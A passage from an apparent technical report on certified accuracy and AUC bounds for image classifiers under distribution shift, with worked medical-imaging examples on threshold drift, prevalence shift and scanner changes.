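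For accuracy, the result reduces to adding two angles. If the old error rate is $\sin^2 a$ and $1-\rho^2=\cos b$, the new error rate is at most $\sin^2(a+b)$. In the example, $a$ is 12.9 degrees and $b$ is 8.1 degrees, so the bound is again 0.129.

The error rate and the distance alone can't give a better bound, because reweighting the same images so that the misclassified ones make up 12.9% instead of 5% gives a population exactly 0.1 away. If all of the classifier's errors are missed pneumonia cases, its error rate doubles to 10% at the hospital with twice as much pneumonia, which is fairly close to 12.9%.

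For AUC, the loss concerns a pair of images, one positive and one negative, and both may come from shifted populations. Because the two are drawn independently, the overlaps multiply. If each class shifts by at most $\rho$, the distance between the old and new populations of pairs is at most

$$\sqrt{1-(1-\rho^2)^2}=\sqrt{\rho^2(2-\rho^2)}$$

For $\rho=0.1$ this is 0.141, and an AUC of 0.95 is guaranteed only to stay above 0.83. The true worst case is probably somewhat better, because the bound allows for a population in which only the wrongly ordered pairs become more common, while a new hospital can only change how common individual images are. A change in the share of pneumonia patients alone doesn't affect AUC, since AUC compares one patient with pneumonia and one without.

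The table shows the formulas' results for a classifier that starts with 95% accuracy and an AUC of 0.95. The second column gives the share of images one would have to replace with entirely new ones to reach each distance.

| Distance $\rho$ | Share of images replaced | Guaranteed accuracy | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 91.5% | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 87.1% | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 7.8% | 76.2% | 0.66 |
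| 0.3 | 17.2% | 63.1% | 0.46 |

These figures assume we know the old accuracy exactly. For a finite test set, Weber and colleagues replace the mean and variance with upper limits that hold simultaneously with 99% confidence. At distance 0.1, this lowers the guarantee from 87.1% to about 85% with 10,000 test images and to about 70% with 200.

### Tests on ImageNet, class shares and coloured digits

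The bound needs only the losses on test images, so it works for a network of any size and requires running the network once per image. Weber and colleagues applied it to EfficientNet-B7, a large ImageNet classifier. They describe the result as the first non-vacuous guarantee of this kind on ImageNet, meaning the first that rules something out. Certifying AUC required tasks with two classes, so they trained one network to tell water ouzels (a kind of bird) from stoves in ImageNet and another to tell birds from horses in CIFAR-10. The resulting curves start near the measured score and fall as the distance grows.

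A curve like this doesn't show how close the bound is to the actual error, so the researchers measured the error on 100,000 versions of CIFAR-10 and of a set of restaurant and shop reviews. The versions had different class shares, and some lacked certain classes or included new ones. The error always stayed within the bounds, but with a clear gap, partly because random class shares rarely produce the worst case. The bound also covers every other kind of shift of the same size, such as more difficult images within each class.

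The gap was much smaller in an experiment with coloured digits, where the bounds on error and AUC were close to the measured values. As in the earlier example of reversed colours, the classifier had learned to rely on colour. The researchers mixed digits in the original colours with others in the reversed colours.

This is almost the best possible case for the bound. If a classifier is perfect on the original digits and always wrong on the reversed ones, its error rate equals the share of reversed digits, which is exactly what the bound gives for a starting error of 0. The bound is much looser for an ordinary classifier. If someone replaces 2% of the images and a classifier with 95% accuracy gets all the new ones wrong, its accuracy falls to about 93%, well above the guaranteed 87.1%. Someone who knows that at most 2% of the images are new can do this calculation directly, without the Hellinger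 distance.

### When every image changes

Suppose all the photographs in the old population are exactly upright and a new camera tilts each one by 5 degrees. The two populations then have no images in common, so the Hellinger distance between them is 1 and the guarantee gives no useful bound. A tilt of 0.1 degrees would have the same effect, because the Hellinger distance measures how much the populations overlap, not how similar their images are.

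The guarantee is stronger if the old photographs were already tilted by varying amounts. Weber and colleagues give the distance between two normal distributions of equal width, whose means differ by $\delta$ standard deviations, as $\sqrt{1-e^{-\delta^2/8}}$. If the original tilt was normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 degrees and was independent of the photograph's subject, tilting every photograph a further 5 degrees would shift the distribution by half a standard deviation. The distance would then be 0.18, and an accuracy of 95% would be guaranteed to stay above 79%. This holds only if the further tilt comes from the camera, because rotation by software leaves traces of interpolation that the old photographs don't have.

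Weber and colleagues used this formula to compare their bound with two earlier ones on two-dimensional synthetic data, shifting every point by the same amount. The earlier bounds depend on how smooth the network is, and they became looser as the network got deeper or wider. Their bound hardly changed because it depends only on the losses. The comparison was possible because the two classes were broad, overlapping clouds of points, so the shifted data still resembled the original.

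A hospital also has to find out how far its new population is from the old one. According to Weber and colleagues, estimating the Hellinger distance from samples of realistic data is largely an open problem. Without an estimate, the hospital knows from the guarantee how accuracy depends on the distance, but not what accuracy to expect.

### Randomising the images to create overlap

If the old and new populations don't overlap, we can make them overlap by altering every image at random before classifying it. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) does this for changes in colour and brightness. Its classifier alters each image once and outputs the network's answer for that copy, whereas the smoothed classifiers that certify single images take a vote over many altered copies.

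Kumar and colleagues measure the shift by the *Wasserstein distance*. Suppose we match each image in the old population with one in the new population and average the distances between matched images. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average that any matching achieves. They measure the distance between two images by the strength of the transformation that turns one into the other, not by their pixels. If a new scanner brightens every X-ray by 0.1, the populations are 0.1 apart. They are also 0.1 apart if it brightens half of the X-rays by 0.2 and leaves the rest unchanged.

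Suppose the random changes have a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the populations are at most $\epsilon$ apart, the theorem states that

$$|\text{accuracy}_{\text{old}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}}|\le 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right)-1$$

With $\sigma=0.2$ and a shift of 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.20. A classifier that gets 90% of the randomly altered X-rays right at the old hospital will get at least 70% right at the new one. Doubling $\sigma$ halves the possible loss to 10 points, but it may also lower accuracy at the old hospital.

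The proof has three steps:

1. Take an X-ray and its brightened version. Their random copies overlap, so the chance of a right answer can differ by no more than the part that doesn't overlap (the total variation distance). For normal distributions, this part is given by the formula above, with the brightness change in place of $\epsilon$.
2. Average this limit over all matched pairs in the two populations.
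3. The formula rises more and more slowly as the change grows, so the average of the limits is no larger than the limit for the average change. The theorem therefore needs only the average, however unevenly the changes are spread over the images.

Kumar and colleagues certify only accuracy, but the same argument extends to AUC. Shifting the positives and shifting the negatives can each lower AUC by at most the amount in the formula. In the example, AUC could drop by up to 0.39.

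### Colour, hue and brightness

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network. Certifying the whole population took about 25 seconds with 100,000 random samples. This is possible because all the samples are used to estimate one number, the accuracy, whereas smoothing usually needs that many for each image.

The strongest result is for hue shifts. Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, so the researchers turn the hue of every image by a random angle from the full circle. An image and its hue-shifted version then have the same distribution of random copies, so a hue shift of any size leaves the accuracy unchanged. The best network had a certified accuracy of 87.9%.

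A colour shift multiplies the red, green and blue values by separate factors and then rescales the image so that its largest value is 1. Keeping one of the three colours at random, rescaling it and setting the others to zero removes the effect of any such shift. This gave a certified accuracy of 87.1%, again for shifts of every size. If the colours are instead multiplied by normally distributed random factors, the guarantee depends on the size of the shift. In one test, the exponents of these factors had a standard deviation of 10. If a factor of 2 counts as a shift of 1, the possible loss is only 4 points per doubling. But random factors that large usually make one colour much stronger than the other two, so this method is nearly the same as keeping a single colour.

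For brightness and saturation, the random changes are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum $a$, and a shift of size $\epsilon$ can lower accuracy by at most $\epsilon/a$. With $a=12$, the largest value in the comparison below, a shift of 1 can lower accuracy by up to about 8 percentage points.

The researchers compared these guarantees with the measured accuracy of an ordinary network on randomly altered images. The guaranteed accuracy was often higher, so the guarantee is not trivial. In the conference version of the paper, *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2023) found similar trends in certified accuracy on photographs of house numbers.

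Much of the practical improvement probably comes from training on randomly altered images. A network trained this way but run without randomisation stayed somewhat above the guarantee for small colour and brightness shifts, and almost equalled it for hue. The proof requires randomisation, but a hospital that only wants better accuracy may not need it.

### Which shifts the theorem covers

The proof requires changes whose amounts add when one is applied after another, as does smoothing over brightness for single images. This rules out rotation and scaling by software. Kumar and colleagues report no results for rotation, scaling or blur.

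Gaussian blur would fit the theorem if we measured it by its squared width. If a classifier blurs every image with a random squared width between 0 and 100, a shift that adds a blur of width 3 has a size of 9 and can lower accuracy by at most 9 points. The difficulty is training a network that still recognises images after a blur of width 10.

We could also use ordinary pixel distance and add pixel noise, which covers every kind of change. Kumar and colleagues do this to certify accuracy against an attacker who chooses how much to alter each image but must keep the average ℓ2 change within a limit. For natural shifts, the guarantee is very weak. The mildest defocus blur in CIFAR-10-C changes images by an average ℓ2 distance of 0.43, and with $\sigma=0.25$ the formula allows a loss of 61 accuracy points. Most other corruptions change images so much that the formula allows a loss of nearly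 100 points.

The theorem also assumes that each image keeps its label when it shifts. If pneumonia becomes more common, some healthy patients in the old population have to be matched with sick ones in the new population. Kumar and colleagues define the distance between images with different labels as infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee in this case. The Hellinger bound handles it easily. At a new hospital, both the mix of patients and the images usually differ, and neither bound alone gives a useful guarantee when both change.

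### A bound from Lipschitz constants

Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, a preprint from February 2026, combine the Wasserstein distance with a bound on how fast the network's output can change. If the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L_f$, the loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L_\ell$ and the images shift by at most $\rho$, they claim that

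$$\text{expected loss}_{\text{new}}\le\text{expected loss}_{\text{old}}+\rho\,L_\ell\,L_f$$

They assume *covariate shift*, which means that the images may change but the probability of each label for a given image may not. They show that some such assumption is necessary by giving an example in which all the labels flip while the images hardly move.

But covariate shift isn't sufficient for the bound to hold either. Suppose an image consists of a single brightness value. In the old population, 99% of images have a brightness of 0.50 and are healthy, and 1% have a brightness of 0.51 and are diseased. In the new population, every image has a brightness of 0.51 and is diseased. The label for each brightness is the same in both populations, so this is a covariate shift, and the Wasserstein distance is only 0.0099. A classifier that always outputs 0, for "healthy", has $L_f=0$ because its output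 never changes. The bound therefore implies that its error stays at 1%, but the error actually rises to 100%.

The proof compares the expected losses at two nearby images but wrongly uses the first image's labels for both. This step would be valid if nearby images always had the same label probabilities, but the probabilities differ wherever a small change in the image separates two classes.

The formula does hold if each image keeps its label when it shifts, as Kumar and colleagues assume. This is reasonable for blur or rotation, since a tilted X-ray shows the same patient, but the distance is then large again. Accuracy can't serve as the loss because it jumps at the decision boundary. We can use a loss that is never smaller than the error rate and falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the margin of the correct class rises from 0 to 0.5. For a network whose margin has a Lipschitz constant of 1,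 the formula then allows the mildest defocus blur to raise the loss by as much as 0.86. For the one-edge image rotated by 5 degrees, it allows a rise of more than 7, although the loss can't exceed 1.

### Certified AUC in a norm ball

The bounds above limit how far a population shifts. The calculation below gives the AUC that remains if every image may change by up to an ℓ2 distance of $r$, as in an ordinary norm-ball certificate. The calculation is this report's own and uses only the result by Cohen and colleagues on how much a change in the image can shift the vote.

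Suppose a smoothed classifier ranks X-rays by the share $p$ of noisy copies that the network labels "pneumonia". We convert this share into a *probit score* $s=\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which doesn't change the ranking. A change of size $r$ moves the probit score by at most $r/\sigma$. In the worst case, the score of the patient with pneumonia falls by that much and the score of the healthy patient rises by as much. The pair therefore stays in the right order if

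$$s_{\text{pneumonia}}-s_{\text{healthy}}>\frac{2r}{\sigma}$$

The certified AUC at radius $r$ is the share of pairs that meet this condition.

We can apply this to the ten X-rays from the beginning by treating their scores as vote shares. With $\sigma=0.25$ and a radius of 0.05, the order of a pair is certain only if their probit scores differ by more than 0.4. The sick patient with a vote share of 0.75 and the healthy patient with 0.70 have probit scores of 0.67 and 0.52, so their order isn't certain. Of the 25 pairs, 19 meet the condition, which gives a certified AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.88 without any change. For accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, which is a probit score of zero, each probit score only has to be more than 0.2 from zero on the correct side. Seven of the ten patients meet this condition, so the certified accuracy is 70%, compared with 80% without any change.

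Suppose the probit scores in a larger population are normally distributed within each group, with mean 1 for pneumonia patients, mean −1 for healthy patients, and standard deviation 1 for both. Certified accuracy with the threshold at zero is then $\Phi(1-r/\sigma)$, and certified AUC is $\Phi(\sqrt2\,(1-r/\sigma))$.

| $r/\sigma$ | Radius for $\sigma=0.25$ | Certified accuracy | Certified AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
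| 0 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

As $r/\sigma$ rises from 0 to 0.5, certified accuracy falls by 0.15 and certified AUC by 0.16. AUC falls even though it doesn't depend on a threshold, because the scores of the two images in a pair can move towards each other. For accuracy, only the image's score moves, and the threshold stays fixed. If only the X-rays of patients with pneumonia can change, the score difference needed to certify a pair's order is halved, and the certified AUC at $r/\sigma=0.5$ is 0.86 instead of 0.76.

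A certified AUC protects against the worst case, in which an attacker makes sick patients look healthier and healthy ones look sicker. Natural shifts, such as a new scanner that darkens every image, often move the scores of both groups in the same direction, which leaves most pairs of sick and healthy patients correctly ranked. The certified AUC can therefore be far below the AUC after a natural shift.

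In practice, the vote shares are estimates, so we need a lower confidence limit for each positive image and an upper one for each negative image. With 500 images in each class, the 1,000 scores then give 250,000 pairs, which we can compare without running the network again. The calculation also works for a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$, where the two scores in a pair must differ by more than $2Lr$.

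Bitterwolf and colleagues (2020) guarantee an AUC for a related task, recognising images unlike any in the training data. A classifier should be less confident about these unfamiliar images than about familiar ones, and the AUC measures how often it is when one image of each kind is picked at random. They use bound propagation to put an upper limit on the classifier's confidence anywhere in an ℓ∞ ball around the unfamiliar image, while the familiar image stays unaltered.

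## What does it mean when accuracy falls more than AUC?

Guarantees for a shifted population are usually far below what a classifier achieves, so a hospital with labelled X-rays from its new scanner will want to measure accuracy and AUC directly. If accuracy has fallen but AUC hasn't, the scores have probably shifted while the operating threshold stayed the same. If both have fallen, the cause is harder to find, because accuracy and AUC don't fall at the same rate even when the threshold is right.

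### A model with two bell curves

Suppose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for healthy patients and mean 2 for pneumonia patients, and half of the patients have pneumonia. The best threshold is 1, halfway between the means, which gives an accuracy of Φ(1) = 0.841. The difference between a random pneumonia patient's score and a random healthy patient's score has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so the AUC, which is the probability that this difference is positive, is Φ(2/√2) = 0.921.

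| Shift | Accuracy, old threshold | AUC | Accuracy, best new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.921 | 0.841 |
| Every score falls by 1 | 0.739 | 0.921 | 0.841 |
| Means move to 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.691 | 0.760 | 0.691 |
| Means move to −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.621 | 0.760 | 0.691 |

If a new scanner lowers every score by 1, half of the pneumonia patients end up below the threshold. *Sensitivity*, the share of sick patients that the classifier flags, drops from 84% to 50%. *Specificity*, the share of healthy patients that it clears, rises from 84% to 98%. The scores still rank the patients in the same order, so AUC doesn't change. Moving the threshold to 0 restores the old accuracy.

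If blur moves the means to 0.5 and 1.5 instead, the two groups overlap more. A threshold of 1 is still the best choice, so resetting it would not improve accuracy.

In general, let $A_{\text{old}}(t)$ and $A_{\text{new}}(t)$ be the accuracy at threshold $t$ before and after the shift, and let $t_0$ be the threshold in use. The loss then splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{old}}(t_0)-A_{\text{new}}(t_0)=\underbrace{\max_t A_{\text{new}}(t)-A_{\text{new}}(t_0)}_{\text{recoverable loss}}+\underbrace{A_{\text{old}}(t_0)-\max_t A_{\text{new}}(t)}_{\text{the rest}}$$

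In the last row of the table, the scores have fallen and moved closer together. Accuracy drops by 22 points, and resetting the threshold recovers 7 of them.

Subtracting the fall in AUC from the fall in accuracy is not a reliable substitute for this calculation. Here it gives 22 − 16 = 6 points, which is nearly right, but only by luck. Suppose a much better classifier has means 4 apart, and a shift brings them to 2 apart, still centred on the same threshold. Accuracy falls from 0.977 to 0.841 and AUC from 0.998 to 0.921. The subtraction gives 6 points again, but moving the threshold would recover none of the loss. When groups that are far apart move closer, many single patients cross the threshold, but most pairs stay in the right order because their scores are so different. For a weak classifier, AUC falls more than accuracy. If the means go from 1 apart to 0 apart, accuracy loses 19 points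 and AUC loses 26.

AUC stays the same under any change that keeps the scores in order. For this reason, *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (Roberts, Hazan and colleagues, 2023) criticises the common practice of reporting AUC on a second set of images as proof that a classifier generalises. Among other additions, it proposes comparing sensitivity and specificity on the old and new images at every fixed threshold and averaging the squared differences. This measure would detect the drop of 1 in every score, which AUC misses.

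A fall in AUC doesn't rule out a threshold problem either. Suppose half the patients are scanned on a new scanner that lowers scores by 1, and the rest on the old one. AUC is 0.921 on each scanner but only 0.897 for all patients together, because the pooled figure also compares sick patients on the new scanner with healthy ones on the old. Accuracy is 0.790 at the old threshold and 0.812 at the best single threshold, while a separate threshold for each scanner restores it to 0.841. A hospital that looked only at the pooled AUC might retrain the network when adding a second threshold would be enough.

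### When few patients are ill

Accuracy can also barely change while AUC falls sharply. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and the hospital chooses the threshold that maximises accuracy. With the means at 0 and 2, this threshold is 2.47, since a lower one would cause too many false alarms among the 950 healthy patients. The classifier finds 16 of the 50 sick patients, raises 6 false alarms and has an accuracy of 96.0%. Now suppose a shift gives both groups a mean of 0. AUC drops from 0.921 to 0.5 and the classifier finds almost none of the sick patients, but accuracy only falls to 94.4%.

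Accuracy can even rise when a classifier misses more cases. With the threshold at 1 and 5% of patients ill with pneumonia, lowering every score by 1 increases accuracy from 84.1% to 95.3%, although the classifier now misses half of the pneumonia cases instead of a sixth. Because accuracy doesn't reflect this loss, medical studies often use *balanced accuracy*, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, which falls from 84.1% to 73.9% in this example.

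*Schroedinger's Threshold* (Opitz, 2024) found a similar mismatch between accuracy and AUC when comparing eleven methods for detecting whether a computer-written text is faithful to its source. On one dataset, the method BLEU had the second-highest accuracy, 89.8%, but an AUC of 0.493, slightly worse than guessing. Three other methods had the same accuracy, probably because all four gave nearly every text the same label.

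A change in class proportions can cause a recoverable loss of accuracy without any change in the images. If the hospital moves the classifier with its threshold of 2.47 to a ward where half of the patients have pneumonia, accuracy falls from 96.0% to 65.6%, and resetting the threshold to 1 raises it to 84.1%. AUC stays at 0.921. The remaining 12 points are lost because the ward is harder to classify than the original population, where calling everybody healthy is right 95% of the time, and not because the classifier got worse. Splitting a loss into a recoverable part and the rest is therefore informative only if the old and new test sets have the same class proportions, or if we use balanced accuracy.

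In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of changing class frequencies on 30 medical image tasks with two to eight classes. They compared test sets with equal class sizes to sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Without any adjustment, accuracy changed by up to 18 points, while AUC stayed stable, as expected. Thresholds tuned on the balanced sets were no longer the best on the imbalanced ones.

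Their remedy needs an estimate of the new proportions but no labelled images from the new site. For two classes, it multiplies each image's odds of disease by the ratio of the new site's overall odds to the old site's. Suppose a score of 0.95 means a 95% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 19 to 1, at a site where half of the patients are ill. Where 5% are ill, the same image has odds of 1 to 1, or a 50% chance. Adjusting the scores to the new proportions reduced errors by 25% on average. The method assumes that pneumonia looks the same in images from both sites, so it doesn't correct for a new scanner.

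### Mammography with new scanners

In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) trained a network to detect breast cancer. They set its threshold where sensitivity equaled specificity on 3,221 cases from one manufacturer's scanner, then tested it on scanners from three other manufacturers. AUC stayed largely the same on all three, but sensitivity and specificity diverged.

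To correct this without labels, they adjust the scores from the new scanner until their distribution matches the old one. Suppose 0.30 is higher than 90% of the scores on the new scanner, and 0.55 is higher than 90% of the scores on the old scanner. The method then replaces 0.30 with 0.55. This preserves the order of the patients, so AUC stays the same, and the old threshold flags the same share of images as it did on the old scanner.

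The table gives Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

| New scanner | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| B (IMS Giotto, Hungary) | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| C (Siemens, UK) | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| D (GE, UK) | 0.644 | 0.640 |

On scanner B, the correction raised balanced accuracy from 65% to 83%, so at least 18 points of the loss were recoverable. On scanners C and D, it did not improve balanced accuracy, because the drift had traded sensitivity for specificity at about equal rates. It still brought sensitivity and specificity back close to the intended balance. A screening programme chooses that balance deliberately, since a missed cancer and a needless recall have very different consequences. Drift can therefore matter even when balanced accuracy stays the same.

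The researchers used 1,000 cases from each new scanner for the matching and found that 250 were enough. They also simulated a software update by sharpening images from the original scanner. The balance between sensitivity and specificity changed abruptly, and matching on the previous two weeks of cases soon restored it. The simulation is weaker evidence than the results from real scanners, because an actual update may change more than sharpness.

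Matching fails if the share of sick patients changes. In the model with two bell curves and a threshold of 1, suppose an outbreak raises pneumonia from 10% to 20% of patients while the scanner stays the same. The classifier should flag more patients, but matching holds the share of flagged patients constant. This effectively raises the threshold to 1.31, and sensitivity falls from 84% to 75%. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend also monitoring the patient population, and they suggest waiting a few days before applying a correction so that someone can look for other causes. They also fit a separate correction for each scanner, which avoids the problem of the pooled threshold.

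Google's mammography system needed a similar threshold reset in 2023. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes running it silently at 12 sites of two London screening services, with a threshold based on older data. AUC was 0.98, the same as in the researchers' retrospective study. But the system flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

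They noticed the problem from the recall rate, which can be calculated without diagnoses. AUC would have been slow to show it, because only 73 of the 9,266 women had a screen-detected cancer. The reset didn't fully solve the problem, as the recall rate at the second service was still twice the human reader's. Recall rates varied a lot from week to week, so two weeks of data may not have been enough to choose the threshold well.

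### Shifts that damage the ranking

In other cases, a new threshold hardly helps. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) trained five kinds of network to recognise glaucoma in retinal photographs. They trained each on one of three public datasets and tested it on the other two, which come from different cameras and hospitals. Mean AUC fell from 0.913 on held-out images from the training dataset to 0.702 on the other datasets, and balanced accuracy fell from about 0.85 to 0.62.

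They then chose a new threshold for each network using 10% of the new images and their labels. On the remaining images, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.616 to 0.639, recovering about a tenth of the loss. The samples contained just 48 to 70 images, so a larger sample might have helped, but probably not by much, because in the model with two bell curves an AUC of 0.702 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of at most 0.65.

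Changing the images or the training helped more. Adjusting the colours of each photograph to match a reference raised the AUC on other datasets to 0.755, and training with stronger random colour changes raised it to 0.754. So part of the loss came from colour. Training on two datasets instead of one made no difference.

Even a very low AUC can have a cause other than a shift. On a fourth dataset, the networks had AUCs between 0.492 and 0.502. Rahman and colleagues then trained networks on that dataset itself, and these also scored close to chance. The images or labels probably contain too little that such networks can learn, in which case correcting for a new camera would not help.

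The fall was smaller for chest X-rays. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from one hospital system and tested them on X-rays from another. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.836 for a ResNet-50 and from 0.935 to 0.810 for a DenseNet-121. The DenseNet-121 therefore did better than the ResNet-50 at the first hospital system but worse at the second.

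The evidence for this reversal is thin. The test set from the old hospital had only 202 images, and the 95% interval for the ResNet's AUC of 0.914 runs from 0.809 to 0.989, which includes its AUC at the new hospital. The labels there came from an automatic program, so labeling errors may also explain some of the fall. Zhang and colleagues also examined which parts of the X-rays influenced the predictions. The DenseNet relied mainly on the upper right lung in 15 of its 18 confident, correct detections and in all 8 of its confident false alarms. This suggests that it had learned where pneumothorax usually appears in the training data rather than what it looks like, which changing the threshold cannot correct.

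Both studies compared images from different hospitals, so they can't isolate the effect of blur. Ishihara and Matsumoto (2023) isolated it by simulation in *Comparing the Robustness of ResNet, Swin-Transformer, and MLP-Mixer under Unique Distribution Shifts*. They blurred retinal photographs with a Gaussian filter, added a little noise and tested networks for detecting diabetic eye disease.

| Network | AUC, unaltered | AUC, blurred | Fall in AUC |
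|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Transformer (four sizes) | 0.912–0.923 | 0.881–0.918 | 0.005–0.037 |
| ResNet (three sizes) | 0.889–0.904 | 0.821–0.860 | 0.030–0.083 |
| MLP-Mixer (two sizes) | 0.812–0.831 | 0.785–0.812 | 0.019–0.027 |

The same blur barely affected some networks but lowered the scores of others by more than 8 points. The researchers suspect that their blur was mild, so a badly focused camera could lower scores further. Uneven lighting lowered the AUC of the Swin-Transformers by 0.028 to 0.049, more than blur did for most of them.

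Neither the chest X-ray study nor the blur experiment measured accuracy at a fixed threshold. AUC fell because the rankings got worse, but a hospital that kept its old threshold might lose far more accuracy than the drops in AUC suggest.

### What AUC averages over

It is easy to read an AUC of 0.92 as "right 92% of the time", but the classifier in the model with two bell curves has an AUC of 0.921 and is right only 84% of the time. A theorem by Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, explains the difference. If the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that 80% of the patients with a score of 0.8 are actually ill, then AUC is an average of accuracies over populations with different shares of sick patients. To compute it:

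1. Draw a random patient from a population in which half are ill, and use that patient's score as the threshold.
2. Find the share of sick patients for which this threshold is the best one.
3. Compute the accuracy in a population with that share, and average over many draws.

(The printed theorem also multiplies the average by one half. That can't be right, since a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1 and an accuracy of 1 in every population.)

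For the two bell curves with means 0 and 2, some of the accuracies in the average are:

| Threshold | Share of sick patients for which it is best | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.841 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.920 |
| 2.47 | 5% | 0.960 |
| 3 | 1.8% | 0.984 |

Thresholds below 1 give the same accuracies in populations where most patients are ill. The average accuracy over all draws is 0.921, which equals the AUC. This average is well above 0.841 because it includes many populations that are mostly ill or mostly healthy, where high accuracy is easy to achieve.

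The theorem also shows that AUC describes a classifier whose threshold is reset perfectly for every population, whereas a hospital usually has one population and a threshold it chose some time ago. Flores and colleagues add that the mix of populations that AUC averages over depends on the classifier's scores. If two classifiers have the same AUC, it may therefore be an average over a different mix for each, and neither mix may resemble the hospital's patients.

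When accuracy falls more than AUC, the classifier that ranks first can change. In Opitz's comparison, ANLI had the highest mean AUC, 0.815 against 0.807 for Q2. But when Opitz set the thresholds on other datasets, as a user with no labelled data would have to, Q2 had the higher accuracy, 75.0% against 74.0%. Both gaps are small. Across all eleven methods, however, mean AUC was 0.739 and mean accuracy was 64.0%, so AUC greatly overstated how well the methods would do with a threshold set on other data.

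### More than two classes

With more than two classes, researchers can average the AUCs of each class against the rest, and this average can be high even when accuracy isn't. A tumour image can score higher for "tumour" than nearly all non-tumour images do, but have a slightly higher score for another class, which the network then gives as its answer. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026), a network that sorts tissue images into nine classes has an AUC of 98.5% and an accuracy of 90.7% on unaltered images, and neither a shift nor a badly chosen threshold explains the gap of 8 points.

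The mean AUC can also hide a failure on one class. If the AUC of one class out of eight drops from 0.95 to 0.55, the mean falls by only 0.05. Some researchers weight the classes by their frequency, and the same drop in a class with 1% of the images would then lower the mean by only 0.004.

A network with many classes has no single threshold, but it can fail in an equivalent way. Suppose a shift adds the same amount to the "dog" score of every image. Each class's scores still rank the images in the same order, so no AUC changes, but the network now labels many cats "dog". Subtracting that amount from every "dog" score restores the lost accuracy. With many classes, recoverable loss should therefore include the accuracy restored by adding the best constant to each class's score.

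Changed class proportions can also affect these AUCs, but only when there are more than two classes. Suppose the AUC for telling cats from dogs is 0.80, and for telling cats from trucks 0.99. If the other images are half dogs and half trucks, the AUC for cats is 0.895. If nine tenths are dogs, it is 0.819, although the network is no worse at either task.

### Calibration and subgroups

A doctor who reads a score as a probability needs it to be calibrated, and neither accuracy nor AUC measures calibration. At the new hospital in the chest X-ray study, the ResNet had similar AUCs for pneumothorax (0.836) and fluid around the lungs (0.855). But its calibration error, the average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency, was 0.022 for pneumothorax and 0.181 for fluid. This may be partly because pneumothorax is rare, so most of its scores are close to 0 and can't be far from the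 actual frequency.

Zhang and colleagues calibrated the scores at the old hospital with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw score by a constant, but this didn't solve the problem. Temperature scaling preserves the order of the scores and the side of 0.5 they fall on, so AUC and accuracy at that threshold stay the same. The calibration error at the new hospital hardly changed, and the networks became more confident when they were wrong. For the ResNet on pneumothorax, the mean confidence of its wrong answers rose from 0.833 to 0.864.

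Matching the distribution of scores worked better in the mammography study. It cut the calibration error on new images from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the 0.13 measured on the original scanner. Moving the threshold would have fixed the decisions but left the scores misleading. Calibration can also drift when neither the scanner nor the accuracy changes, according to the review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), so stable accuracy isn't evidence that the probabilities are still reliable.

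A classifier with a good overall AUC can still fail in a subgroup. In the model with two bell curves, suppose the classifier is useless for a tenth of the patients, whose scores have a mean of 1 whether or not they are ill. The AUC for all patients falls only from 0.921 to 0.888.

Computing AUC separately for each group would reveal this failure but can miss others, such as poor calibration in one group. Flores and colleagues examined predictions of which hospital patients would die, based on clinical data rather than images. AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for white patients. But the scores were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients, so a fixed threshold would work less well for African American patients than their AUC suggests. The data included too few African American patients and deaths to generalise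 from this example.

### Certified accuracy beside AUC

Certified accuracy, too, can fall either because a classifier needs a new threshold or because it separates the groups less well, and certified accuracy alone doesn't show which. The smoothed classifier in the earlier calculation of certified AUC, with mean probit scores of 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones, had a certified accuracy of 0.69 at a radius of 0.125. If a shift lowers every probit score by 1, certified accuracy falls to 0.62 while AUC stays at 0.92, and resetting the vote threshold brings certified accuracy back to 0.69. If the shift instead halves the distance between the groups, certified accuracy falls to 0.50 and AUC to 0.76, and resetting the threshold doesn't help.

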